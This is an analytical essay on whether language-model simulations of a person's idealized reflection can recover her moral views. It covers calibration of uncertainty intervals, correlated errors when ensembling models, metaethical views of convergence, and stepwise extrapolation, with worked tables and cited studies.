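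A more cautious option is to act only on what the endpoints have in common. Arbital recommends this for disagreements between people. The AI should stop everyone from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose on reflection, and leave pizza toppings alone. Arbital treats some conflicts within one person similarly. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what this person would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the problem was explained, the AI could fall back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose.

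Carlsmith also thinks that some conclusions would survive almost any reasonable idealization. None of Carlsmith's plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for Carlsmith to do that now, whichever of them is the right guide. Two commenters under *Alignment* are more optimistic. One expects that people would love a great many of the worlds that extrapolation might choose, so even a random pick among them would be very good. The other guesses that reflection moves in a fairly stable direction at first, even if it has no final destination. This commenter would therefore stop after a moderate amount of reflection, which would also bring the target closer to the data.

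Acting only on common ground seems the best answer to the problem of multiple endpoints, but it makes simulation less useful. Ana will often already accept the conclusions that all her endpoints share. A designer who asks whether insects' interests matter wants help with a contested question, and Ana's endpoints are most likely to differ on contested questions.

There may also be easier ways to find the common ground than simulating centuries of thought. Kazeev and Phan did no such simulation to propose their fixed requirements for AI, which include honesty and factual accuracy. They describe these as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, though they may be wrong about this.

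A commenter under *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some of a person's idealized selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, the correct report about Ana is that her endpoint is 30 or 80 depending on the route, and more data about her could not narrow it to a single number.

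### When falling back on the default does no harm

If every reasonable route led everyone to the same conclusion, it wouldn't matter which route a simulation took or whose reflection it simulated. A model with no information about Ana could still produce the correct endpoint for her if its default answer was that conclusion. Someone who expects this convergence can accept that the simulated endpoint is the model's default and deny that this makes it wrong.

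For this to work, people's endpoints must be close together and the default must be close to their average. If the endpoints have a spread of *T* and the default is *b* points from their average, giving everyone the default has a typical error of √(*T*² + *b*²).

| | Default equals the average endpoint | Default is 40 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints converge (spread of 2) | 2 | 40 |
| Endpoints stay divided (spread of 20) | 20 | 45 |

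Convergence is therefore little help if the default is wrong. An optimist could argue that the default is probably better than the average person's present opinion, because a model has learned from more moral arguments than anyone could read. The larger models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* were further from the American average. This could mean that more capable models are closer to where reflection would take everyone, or equally that developers' training affects larger models more. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody knows where reflection would take everyone.

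History gives some reason for caution. Arbital discusses the worry that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. A language model trained only on Greek texts of the time might well have had a similar default and eloquent arguments for it.

A simulation cannot establish either condition by itself. Agreement among simulated endpoints doesn't prove convergence, since low retention would also produce agreement. The model's defense of its default doesn't show that the default is right, because the prior that produced the default would also shape the defense. The simulated Ana's approval of the process that produced her is weak evidence too. Carlsmith considers this kind of approval too easy to obtain, because people brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

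Researchers could learn a little more by fine-tuning the model to shift its default, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did. If the simulated endpoints agreed with one another and did not change when the default did, the default would not explain their agreement. The agreement could still come from a stereotype of what wise people conclude, or from real convergence.

### Realist and anti-realist views of the default

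How much someone would mind losing Ana's individual views depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can easily answer Enoch's question, because reflection can improve a person's judgment as charged batteries improve a watch. On their view, if Ana still rejected a true moral claim after reflecting, she would be mistaken, and a simulation that lost her disagreement would lose only an error.

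But a realist who trusts the model this far has little reason to simulate Ana, because it would be simpler to ask the model what is right, without interviewing anyone. The model would then have to be good at ethics, and ethics has no equivalent of a proof checker. The commenter who collected objections under *Alignment* also cites Carlsmith's argument about how anyone could know moral truths of this kind. Realists widely accept that these truths have no causal effect on the natural world, which makes it hard to explain how people's beliefs could come to match them. If people's beliefs don't match these truths, a model that learned its ethics from their writing is unlikely to do better.

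Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Many hold that what is valuable for Ana depends on her own attitudes, idealized to some degree. On this view, a simulation that drops her deviation from the default loses part of the correct answer. These anti-realists can still hope for convergence, since people have similar brains and share much of their culture, but someone would have to demonstrate it as a fact about human psychology.

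In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay when describing this idea. They think that some disagreements would survive any amount of argument, and that societies hold together because their members share ways of resolving conflicts. They worry that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. Presenting a model's default as everyone's reflective endpoint could have that effect.

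The two camps do not always disagree about convergence. A realist can believe that some people's biases would survive any amount of reflection. As Norlin points out, a theory can require full information and still allow the answer to differ from person to person.

For someone unsure whether reflection converges, accepting the default makes most sense if they have no firm views to lose. If reflection converges, the default may be right, and if it doesn't, no endpoint is better than any other, so they lose nothing. If Ana has never thought much about insects, she may not mind an answer of 70 that could as easily have been 40. But if she has spent her life caring for the sick and is certain that people come first, she would be giving up something that matters to her. Unless reflection converges, there is no more reason to treat the default as her answer than the view she already holds.

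## Reporting calibrated uncertainty about the endpoint

A simulation of Ana could be useful without being accurate, as long as it came with a calibrated estimate of how wrong it might be. Calibrated means that 80% of the simulator's 80% intervals contain the truth. Suppose a report put her endpoint on insects between 42 and 90, instead of at 66. A decision-maker could then choose something acceptable across that whole range, such as cheap protections for insects that would be easy to reverse.

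The interval has to be narrower than one anybody could give without reading Ana's interview. Otherwise the simulation has added nothing, even if the interval is certain to contain her endpoint, as one from 0 to 100 would be. Intervals stated at 80% also have to contain people's endpoints about 80% of the time, and no one can check whether they do.

### How much the evidence can narrow an interval

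Before reading anything about Ana, a simulator that knew how people's endpoints were distributed would have an uncertainty of *T*, their spread. In the normal case, the evidence about her reduces this to

*T* × √(1 − *s*)

The table applies this formula to a spread of 20 points.

| Retention (*s*) | Correlation with the truth | 80% interval | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±25.6 | – |
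| 0.04 | 0.20 | ±25.1 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | ±24.3 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | ±22.2 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | ±18.1 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | ±12.8 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | ±8.1 | 68% |

The average correlation in the mega-study was about 0.20, so calibrated intervals there would be only 2% narrower than intervals for a complete stranger. Halving the width takes a correlation of 0.87, which is close to the 0.90 correlation between the choices Park and colleagues' participants made in economic games and the choices they had made two weeks earlier.

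A 2% reduction would rarely change a decision. Suppose a policy makes sense only if Ana's endpoint is above 50. With a default of 70 and no evidence about her, there is an 84% chance that it is. When *s* is 0.04, typical evidence moves the estimate down or up by 4 points, so the probability becomes 79% or 89%. When *s* is 0.75, typical evidence changes it to 61% or nearly 100%.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used similar arithmetic to estimate how many survey participants simulations could replace. Adding simulated answers to human ones can reduce an estimate's variance by a fraction no larger than the squared correlation between the two. They reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 and checked whether the simulations predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition. The median correlation was 0.028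 and the highest was 0.26, which could cut the variance by at most 6.7%, about as much as adding seven people to a sample of a hundred. In an experiment on how framing affects choices, the simulated effect was close to the average human effect (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003.

Wang and colleagues then ran a test that should have been easier. It asked how Democrats and Republicans see each other, and the models were given each person's party. GPT-5.4 did best of the six models, with an average correlation of 0.22, which would narrow an interval by 2.5%.

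Simulated answers don't reflect this uncertainty by themselves. In the mega-study, they spread 0.63 times as widely as people's answers, about three times what their correlation with those answers justified. Even if the simulations got the average answer right, taking each one at face value would give a typical error of 1.07*T*, compared with *T* for giving everyone the average answer. To correct this, a designer would have to shrink each simulated person's deviation from the average to about a third of its size, and would need real people's answers to learn how much to shrink it.

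Calibration also describes only the average over people. Suppose retention is 0.1 and the simulator is perfectly calibrated, so its 80% intervals contain 80% of people's endpoints. Ana's true endpoint is 30, but the simulator's estimates of it average 66 and each interval extends only 24 points either way, so the intervals would contain her endpoint about 3% of the time. Intervals for her neighbor, whose endpoint is 90, would contain it 85% of the time. Peng and colleagues found a related pattern in real data, where simulations tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Hedging across such intervals would therefore work worst for the people who disagree most with the default.

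### When the actual error exceeds the stated error

The simplest way to get an interval is to ask the model for one. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Depending on the model and its settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning effort produced wider intervals but did not consistently improve calibration. When the models were unsure about health statistics, they also seemed to use a default value, with a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%.

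Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave models rough estimation problems and found that their 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time. They suggest that models act as if they were sampling only from the middle of the range they consider possible. Even when a model analyzes a dataset, its intervals can be too narrow. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time.

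If errors are normally distributed, we can easily calculate how quickly coverage falls when the actual error is larger than the stated one.

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage if errors are twice as large | Actual coverage if errors are three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% | 42% |
| 95% | 67% | 49% |
| 99% | 80% | 61% |

By this calculation, the models that Epstein and colleagues tested made errors about 2.8 times as large as their intervals implied. The factor is 3.4 for the best case in the study by Hobor and colleagues.

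Models are not always this overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of the models tested had better Brier scores than the human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. But unlike these multiple-choice questions, questions about ideal reflection have no known answers.

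*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model's confidence on 87 open problems in geometry. The model gave itself a 62% chance of success on average and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was more useful. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. A simulator's stated confidence could likewise be far too high but still indicate which of its answers deserve the most doubt.

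### Forecasting American moral opinion

Ghenis's *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026) is the closest test of calibration about moral views. Ghenis proposes treating AI alignment partly as a forecasting problem. An AI would predict where people's values are heading, state its uncertainty, and prefer actions that hold up across the plausible futures. This proposal applies the calibrated-uncertainty reply to a whole population. Ghenis tested whether language models could make the forecasts.

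The data came from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. In the first test, a version of GPT-3.5 received the results up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024 on 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. Ghenis counts 15 of the 16 directions as correct, but the results table marks two as wrong. In one, the share of people calling themselves liberal had not changed. In the other, opposition to the death penalty rose from 32% to 40%, but the model had predicted a fall to 30%. The model was also effectively predicting less than 14 years ahead, because its training text ran to September 2021 and could have included much of the trend.

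The test of GPT-4o was cleaner because its training ended before anyone collected the 2024 answers. The share of Americans who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%, which is 14.3 points below the prediction, an error nearly five times the interval's 3-point margin. A forecast of no change from 2021 would have missed by about 7 points. GPT-4o also predicted 73% support for legal marijuana, with an interval from 70% to 76%, and the actual figure was 68.5%.

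Ghenis then compared GPT-4o's intervals with the 2024 results on 17 questions. The 80% intervals contained the result on 10 questions (59%), compared with the roughly 14 expected from a calibrated forecaster. The 50% intervals were much closer to calibrated, at 47%. The intervals therefore made roughly the right allowance for ordinary changes but too little for large ones, which fits Epstein and colleagues' explanation. In the tests of directly requested 90% intervals, both language models and standard statistical forecasts had coverage of only about 40–50%, which corresponds to errors 2.4 to 3.1 times as large as stated.

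These results need some caution because they rest on only seventeen questions, and the answers may move together. The models are old, and a current system might have done much better. The survey also switched from face-to-face interviews to mainly web questionnaires, which may have made people more candid about sensitive topics, so some of the drop in acceptance may not be a change of opinion. However, a calibrated forecaster has to allow for anything that could affect the result, including a change in how people take the survey.

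Ghenis thinks the drop is probably temporary and argues that what people would value after extended reflection, once free of scarcity, matters more. As a clue, Ghenis notes that 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest, but accepts that income may not have caused this gap. The long-term trend may well resume. But if every missed forecast counts as noise because the real target is what people would value after reflection, no survey can ever show that the interval around that target was too narrow.

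Ghenis widened the study's forecast intervals by 21%, a figure chosen to fit the 2024 results, and extended the forecasts to 2100.

| Acceptance of same-sex relations | Forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 66% | 57–75% |
| 2050 | 75% | 64–86% |
| 2100 | 80% | 69–91% |

The interval for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050. The same is true of five of the seven questions with published long-range forecasts. The second half of the century very likely adds some uncertainty about American moral opinion, which these intervals don't reflect. A separate problem is that the interval for marijuana extends to 103%.

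### Why recalibration needs outcomes

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Hobor and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which starts with questions whose answers are known. For each question, they divided the model's error by the width of its stated interval. They found the ratio that about 95% of these questions stayed below and used it to rescale the intervals on other questions. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues used a similar method to raise the coverage of their 99% intervals from 65% to 99%.

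The method works no matter how bad the model is, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means the new question must be like another random draw from the pool that supplied the calibration questions. Hobor and colleagues met this condition by calibrating each of their four datasets separately, so the correction for a health question came from other questions in the same dataset. Reflective endpoints have no such pool, because nobody knows the answer to even one question about them.

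The same problem arises for a simulation of humanity as a whole. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, studied confidence intervals for the average answer to a survey question. Suppose 40% of people would agree with a statement but 60% of simulated people do. Adding more simulated people narrows the interval around 60% until it excludes the true 40%. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used past questions with real answers to find how many simulated people they could include before the intervals missed the true average too often. On American opinion questions, they estimated that GPT-4o was worth about 58 real respondents.

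If even one simulated person is too many, the method uses none and reports the whole range of possible answers, which is the right response when no simulation is usable. But the method can detect this problem only if the new question comes from the same distribution as the past ones.

Designers could calibrate a simulator on something similar to ideal reflection, such as deliberative polls. Suppose its errors on these polls have a spread of 10 points, and the designers widen its intervals until 90% of them contain the real result. If its errors at the endpoint have a spread of 30 points, intervals of the same width will contain the correct answer only 42% of the time, and the designers couldn't detect this from the polls.

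Transferring a correction can be risky even between two groups of Americans. Wang and colleagues used up to 500 people's answers about the opposing party to correct simulations of a second group. For GPT-4.1-mini, this reduced the average gap between the simulated results and the first group's real ones from 46.6 points to 3.5. For Llama 4 Scout, when it was given only each person's party, a correction based on fewer answers increased the gap from 33 points to 37. The second group had never answered these questions, so the researchers do not claim that any corrected results are accurate for it. They point out that human answers can correct an average error but cannot supply missing information about individuals.

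*OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different hardware, offers a practical way to handle unfamiliar cases. Its 80% conformal intervals worked on new workloads within the range it had been tested on, but failed outside that range. The tool therefore records the limits of its training data on seven variables. If a request falls outside any of these limits, it labels the prediction as low confidence, however narrow the interval is. A simulator with a similar rule would label every prediction about a reflective endpoint as low confidence.

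AI systems can make good forecasts when outcomes are available. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds contests between professional forecasters and bots. In mid-2025 the professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, written by the organizers of another contest, reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

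But the answers to these questions become known within months. One question from the spring Metaculus contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Developers could soon check whether events that a system rated 80% likely had happened 80% of the time, and adjust the system if not. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust a system's judgment on harder ones, but developers can't use it to work out how much wider the intervals should be when the question is what Ana would think after centuries of reflection.

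### The rate of decay at which the reply fails

The reply becomes uninformative as retention approaches zero. When *s* is small, the evidence narrows an interval by a fraction of about *s*/2, so the benefit shrinks in proportion to retention. If designers want Ana's interval to be at least 10% narrower than a stranger's, *s* must be at least 0.19. Retention falls below 0.19 at 1.5 times the distance where *s* is 1/2 on the faster decay curve, 2.4 times that distance on the exponential one and 4.3 times on the slower one.

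The report can be true even when retention is low. However far away the endpoint is, a simulator that has lost all information about Ana is uncertain by only *T*, and it could report that. But nobody knows *T* at the endpoint, or how far the default is from people's average endpoint. With a spread of 20, a 90% interval extends 33 points on either side of the default. If the average endpoint is 20 points from the default, this interval covers 74% of people. If it is 40 points away, the interval covers 36%.

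In general, the report becomes false when the actual error grows faster with distance than the stated width. Even if the error outgrows the width by only 20% for each unit of distance, intervals that began with 90% coverage will have 57% after four units. The long-range forecasts for the General Social Survey illustrate this risk, because most of their intervals stopped widening after 2050.

A simulator could still give an honest warning that it can't distinguish Ana's endpoint from her neighbor's and that nobody knows how far either is from the default. This would be a good reason to delay decisions that are hard to reverse, as the AI in Yudkowsky's essay does when its extrapolations spread too widely. It would also be a reason to hedge over almost the whole scale. Ghenis also recommends forbidding anyone from using value forecasts to override people's explicit present preferences without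 a democratic mandate. These precautions are all sensible, but designers could adopt them without simulating Ana.

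## Combining many simulations

A designer could also try to reduce the error instead of only reporting it, by simulating Ana's reflection many times and trusting the conclusions that the runs share. The runs could use different prompts, arguments and models. One run might give too much weight to a stray remark in her interview, but a thousand varied runs probably wouldn't all do so.

The hope that combining many simulations will improve accuracy comes from research on the wisdom of crowds. If guesses have independent errors and no common bias, the typical error of their average is the typical error of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging a hundred simulations would then reduce the typical error to a tenth. But simulations of the same person are unlikely to have independent errors or to be free of a common bias.

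### What averaging can remove

Call the average error of a run its bias, and let *V* be the variance of a run's error around that average. Let *p* be the correlation between the errors of any two runs. The average of *n* runs then has an expected squared error of

bias² + *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*/*n*

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows, so the other terms set a floor. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this kind of floor classical portfolio theory. An investor who buys more stocks is still exposed to a crash that hits all of them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar floor for the chance that a group of equally correlated models gives a wrong answer.

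If *p* is 0.6 and there is no bias, averaging ten runs is as accurate as averaging 1.56 independent ones, and averaging infinitely many is as accurate as averaging 1.67. This value of *p* is realistic for different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Errors on the same question correlated at 0.59 between models and at 0.91 between runs of one model. Averaging 30 runs of one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the runs had been independent and unbiased on each question. When copies of a model debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

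Low retention produces an error that all runs share. Each run of a model keeps only *sD* of Ana's deviation on average, so every run misses the same (1 − *s*)*D*. With a deviation of −40 and retention of 0.1, that is 36 points. For Ana alone, this shortfall counts as bias. Across many people, whose deviations have different signs, it can average out to zero and appear in *pV* instead. It doesn't shrink as *n* grows in either case. Runs that use the same interview also share its noise. For example, if Ana was in an unusual mood that day, her mood could affect every run.

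Suppose the runs scatter around 66 with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average of a hundred runs would have a standard error of only 1.2 points, so Ana's endpoint would seem to lie between about 64 and 68, when it is really 30.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found an error of this kind when it compared simulated people with a real media survey. For one model, EXAONE, about two-thirds of the variance in answers was noise between repeated runs. But averaging three answers per simulated person left the panel's error at 13.7 percentage points, the same as with one answer each. Each run already averaged over thousands of simulated people, which removed most of the noise, so almost all of the remaining error was shared.

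### How far different models err together

Combining different models should help more than combining repeated runs of one model, since developers train them differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models' mistakes are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This is a rate of agreement and can't be used as *p*. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from mistakes in the human ratings, which add the same error to every model's score.

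More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Better models make fewer mistakes, but combining them may remove a smaller share of the mistakes they still make.

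Models also resemble one another when there is no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and found that the average similarity between different models' responses was 71% to 82%. They warned that combining models may not produce real diversity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that the study had no human comparison, and that responses with different ideas can score as highly similar because they answer the same request. Some excess similarity remained in their stricter test. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. This is a reason to vary prompts when simulating Ana, though more varied answers are not necessarily more accurate.

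The evidence closest to Leike's proposal comes from simulations of public opinion. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 16 models estimate how populations answered 961 survey questions. The best model was as accurate as a poll of 23 random people. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 16 together would have been as accurate as a poll of 207, but the best combination only matched a poll of 25. Adding a second model typically improved on the stronger model alone by 2.7%, while running the same model twice improved it by 1–3%. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

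Giving a model real poll results helped more than combining it with other models. On recent American polls, the best model was as informative as 31 respondents by itself and 33 when combined with 12 others. Showing it the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised this to 38.5. Bang and colleagues explain that a model tends to make similar errors on related questions, so a known answer to one question helps correct another. Reflective endpoints have no known answers, so simulations of them can't be corrected this way.

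These results concern a population's average opinion, so they mostly measure errors in the default. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) provides some evidence about individuals, measuring how much answers varied in ways that a short description of each person could not explain. This variance was 0.81 for real people but 0.26 and 0.15 for two models from different companies. Both models therefore lost most of what distinguishes people who fit the same description. They also tended to rely most on the description for the same questions.

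A designer could choose models for their differences. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated runs of one model of equal quality. But in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other equally capable groups, and the difference could have been due to chance. Unanimous answers can also be wrong more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In Chen's main test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the math problems, compared with a predicted 2.3%, though that 5.2% is only 17 problems.

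A majority vote may be wrong even when at least one model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4% of the legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but nobody could have identified that model without an answer key.

### Averaging the models in the deliberation tests

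The America in One Room test shows how averaging can help. On questions about the opposing party, Wali and Tayyab found shifts ranging from −1.42 to +0.50 across the five models. The average of these shifts is −0.66, compared with −0.21 for the real participants. That average is closer to the participants' shift than the result from any single model except DeepSeek, because some models shifted too far down and others not far enough.

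The average is still three times too large. Relying on the three models with the most similar results would have given a worse answer, because they were also the furthest from the real shift. The models also simulated different numbers of people, and weighting each model by that number gives −0.52, which is two and a half times too large.

Only the results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini can be corrected for the reverse-scored question. Their average is −0.43 with the original scoring, about twice the real shift. With the corrected scoring, it is −0.39, more than a third smaller than the corrected real shift of −0.62. In both cases, the average is closer to the real shift than either model's result alone.

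In the Shin-Kori results, averaging the six models' estimates reduced the error before deliberation but not after. Before the simulated citizens read anything, the models missed the real panel's support for resuming construction by 17 percentage points on average. Some were too high and others too low, so their combined average of 54.8% was only 2 points from the panel's 57.0%. After the debates, the models missed by 18 points on average, but every model was too low, so their combined average of 41.5% was also 18 points from the panel's 59.2%.

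The same researchers' survey of fictional Korean citizens helps test whether agreement among models is a good reason to trust their answers. The table compares six models with real survey results on eight policy choices, starting with the choice the models agreed on most.

| Percentage preferring the first option | Real people | Range of the six models | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 56 | 2–11 | 7 |
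| Climate adaptation over renewable energy | 70 | 81–100 | 91 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 80–100 | 93 |
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 69–100 | 89 |
| Penalties over voluntary environmental efforts | 54 | 1–43 | 28 |
| More childcare support over a better curriculum | 58 | 43–92 | 73 |
| Renewable technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12–71 | 52 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved homes | 53 | 16–100 | 50 |

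On the four questions where the models agreed most, their average was off by 31 points, compared with 11 points on the other four. This is partly because the real public was divided on every question, so any near-unanimous answer had to be wrong. Agreement might be a better sign of accuracy on questions that people answer almost unanimously, but a contested moral question that someone wants Ana's view on is unlikely to be one of them.

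### Comparing people with models

An ensemble is more useful for testing whether the endpoint reflects the person's view or the model's. A designer could give several models the same set of interviews, have each model simulate every person interviewed, and compare how much the endpoints vary by person and by model. In this invented example, each number is the average of many runs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
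|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 66 | 41 | 82 | 63 |
| Her neighbor | 72 | 46 | 86 | 68 |
| Her sister | 69 | 42 | 84 | 65 |
| **Average** | 69 | 43 | 84 | 65 |

The three people's averages differ by at most 5 points, while the models' averages differ by up to 41. Knowing which model produced an endpoint is enough to guess it to within a few points, but Ana's endpoints range from 41 to 82. The endpoints therefore depend mainly on the model rather than the person being simulated, and reporting only Ana's average of 63 would hide this.

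Statisticians call the general method *generalizability theory*, and Ahn and colleagues used it to separate stable differences between people from noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, explains how to include prompts and repeated runs in the same design. A designer could add argument order in the same way.

The tutorial distinguishes a model that scores everyone higher from one that ranks people differently. If Model A placed Ana below her neighbor and Model B placed her above, the two models' average scores could still be identical. Such a difference in ranking would also count against treating the endpoint as Ana's. Distinguishing it from random scatter requires repeated runs.

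The comparison should also look at each question separately. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave models different personas and a set of situations to judge. The persona explained about 3.7% of the variance in answers, and the situation explained about 39%. But a persona might change the answer to one situation and not another, and the analysis did not separate such effects from the remaining variance. Since most of the stable differences between real people are specific to particular questions, averaging over questions could hide most of what a simulation preserves.

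The Korean survey in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* allows a rough version of the test. On the housing question, between 97% and 100% of the citizens simulated by GPT-6-sol chose easier loans, whatever their sex, age group or marital status. Across the six models, that share ranged from 16% to 100%. The answer is therefore far easier to predict from the model used than from the demographic group. However, groups vary less than individuals, so a full test would have to compare individuals.

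The test can show that an endpoint depends on the model, but not that it is faithful to the person. If endpoints vary more with the person than with the model, the models may still be applying the same stereotype of retired nurses, or responding to the same noise in Ana's interview. If simulated endpoints hardly vary from person to person, people's actual endpoints may converge. In that case, large differences between models would still show that most of them are wrong.

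Agreement across models also cannot rule out a prior they all share. Suppose every model has the same retention, *s*, but its own default, and the defaults have a spread of *M*. If people's true endpoints have a spread of *T*, the simulated endpoints vary by √*s* × *T* between people and by (1 − *s*) × *M* between models. With retention of 0.1 and a spread of 20 among people's true endpoints, the difference between people is 6.3 points. If the defaults also have a spread of 20, the difference between models is 18 points, and the test correctly shows that the endpoints depend mainly on the model. If the defaults have a spread of only 5, the difference between models is 4.5 points, so the person seems to matter more, even though every model has lost nine-tenths of Ana's deviation.

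Different models can have closely matching defaults. On the Korean question about support for families, all six models put support for tax benefits between 2% and 11%, and someone without the survey might have taken this agreement for a fact about Koreans. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search lack the same information because they draw on largely the same public record. Adding more models trained on that record would not solve the problem. Shifting a model's default by fine-tuning, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, would be a better check.

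### When averaging stops helping

Averaging removes random error at any distance from the data. But the shortfall grows as retention falls, and it becomes larger than the random part of a run's error when

(1 − *s*)|*D*| > √((1 − *p*)*V*)

When the shortfall shared by all runs is larger than their random scatter, averaging even infinitely many runs removes less than half of the squared error. Suppose that Ana's deviation is −40, runs scatter randomly by 12 points, and they share no error except the shortfall. The shortfall is then 40(1 − *s*) points, which exceeds the scatter when *s* is below 0.7.

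| Retention (*s*) | Typical error of one run | Error of the average of infinitely many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 17.0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 37.9 | 36 |

Averaging removes two-thirds of the typical error when retention is 0.9, but only 5% when it is 0.1. Any other shared error makes averaging even less useful. With *p* at 0.6, averaging can remove at most 40% of the variance, even for someone whose true endpoint is exactly the default.

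Ana's retention falls below 0.7 at 0.4 to 0.7 times the distance where *s* is 1/2, depending on the decay curve. Her neighbor's endpoint is only 20 points from the default, so the condition holds for the neighbor only once *s* is below 0.4, at 1.1 to 1.5 times that distance. Averaging therefore stops helping first for people who differ most from the default.

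## Extrapolating in small steps

Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, but a designer could try to prevent the error by having the model extrapolate only a short way from what it already has. The model would simulate an Ana who has read one more article about insect brains, then an Ana who has also thought about it for a week, and so on until the changes add up to ideal reflection. It would never have to predict her views after centuries of reflection in a single step.

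At each step, the model receives a description of the simulated person's current view and one new fact or argument. For example, it might receive a paragraph explaining why Ana puts her concern for insects at 10 out of 100, along with a study of how injured flies behave. The model then writes the view Ana would hold after considering the study, which becomes the starting point for the next step.

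A single step seems to be the kind of question that simulations answer best, but errors from all the earlier steps carry over into each new one.

### One leap or many

Suppose that no new information about Ana enters after the start and that retention multiplies along the chain. If one step keeps 90% of her deviation from the default and the next keeps 90% of what remains, the two together keep 81%. If a single leap over a distance *d* has retention *s*(*d*), then *n* equal steps over the same distance have retention

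*s*(*d*/*n*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the three decay curves, with *d* = 3 in each curve's own units.

| Decay curve | One leap | Three steps | Nine steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, 1/(1 + *d*) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Exponential, exp(−*d*) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Faster, exp(−*d*²) | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

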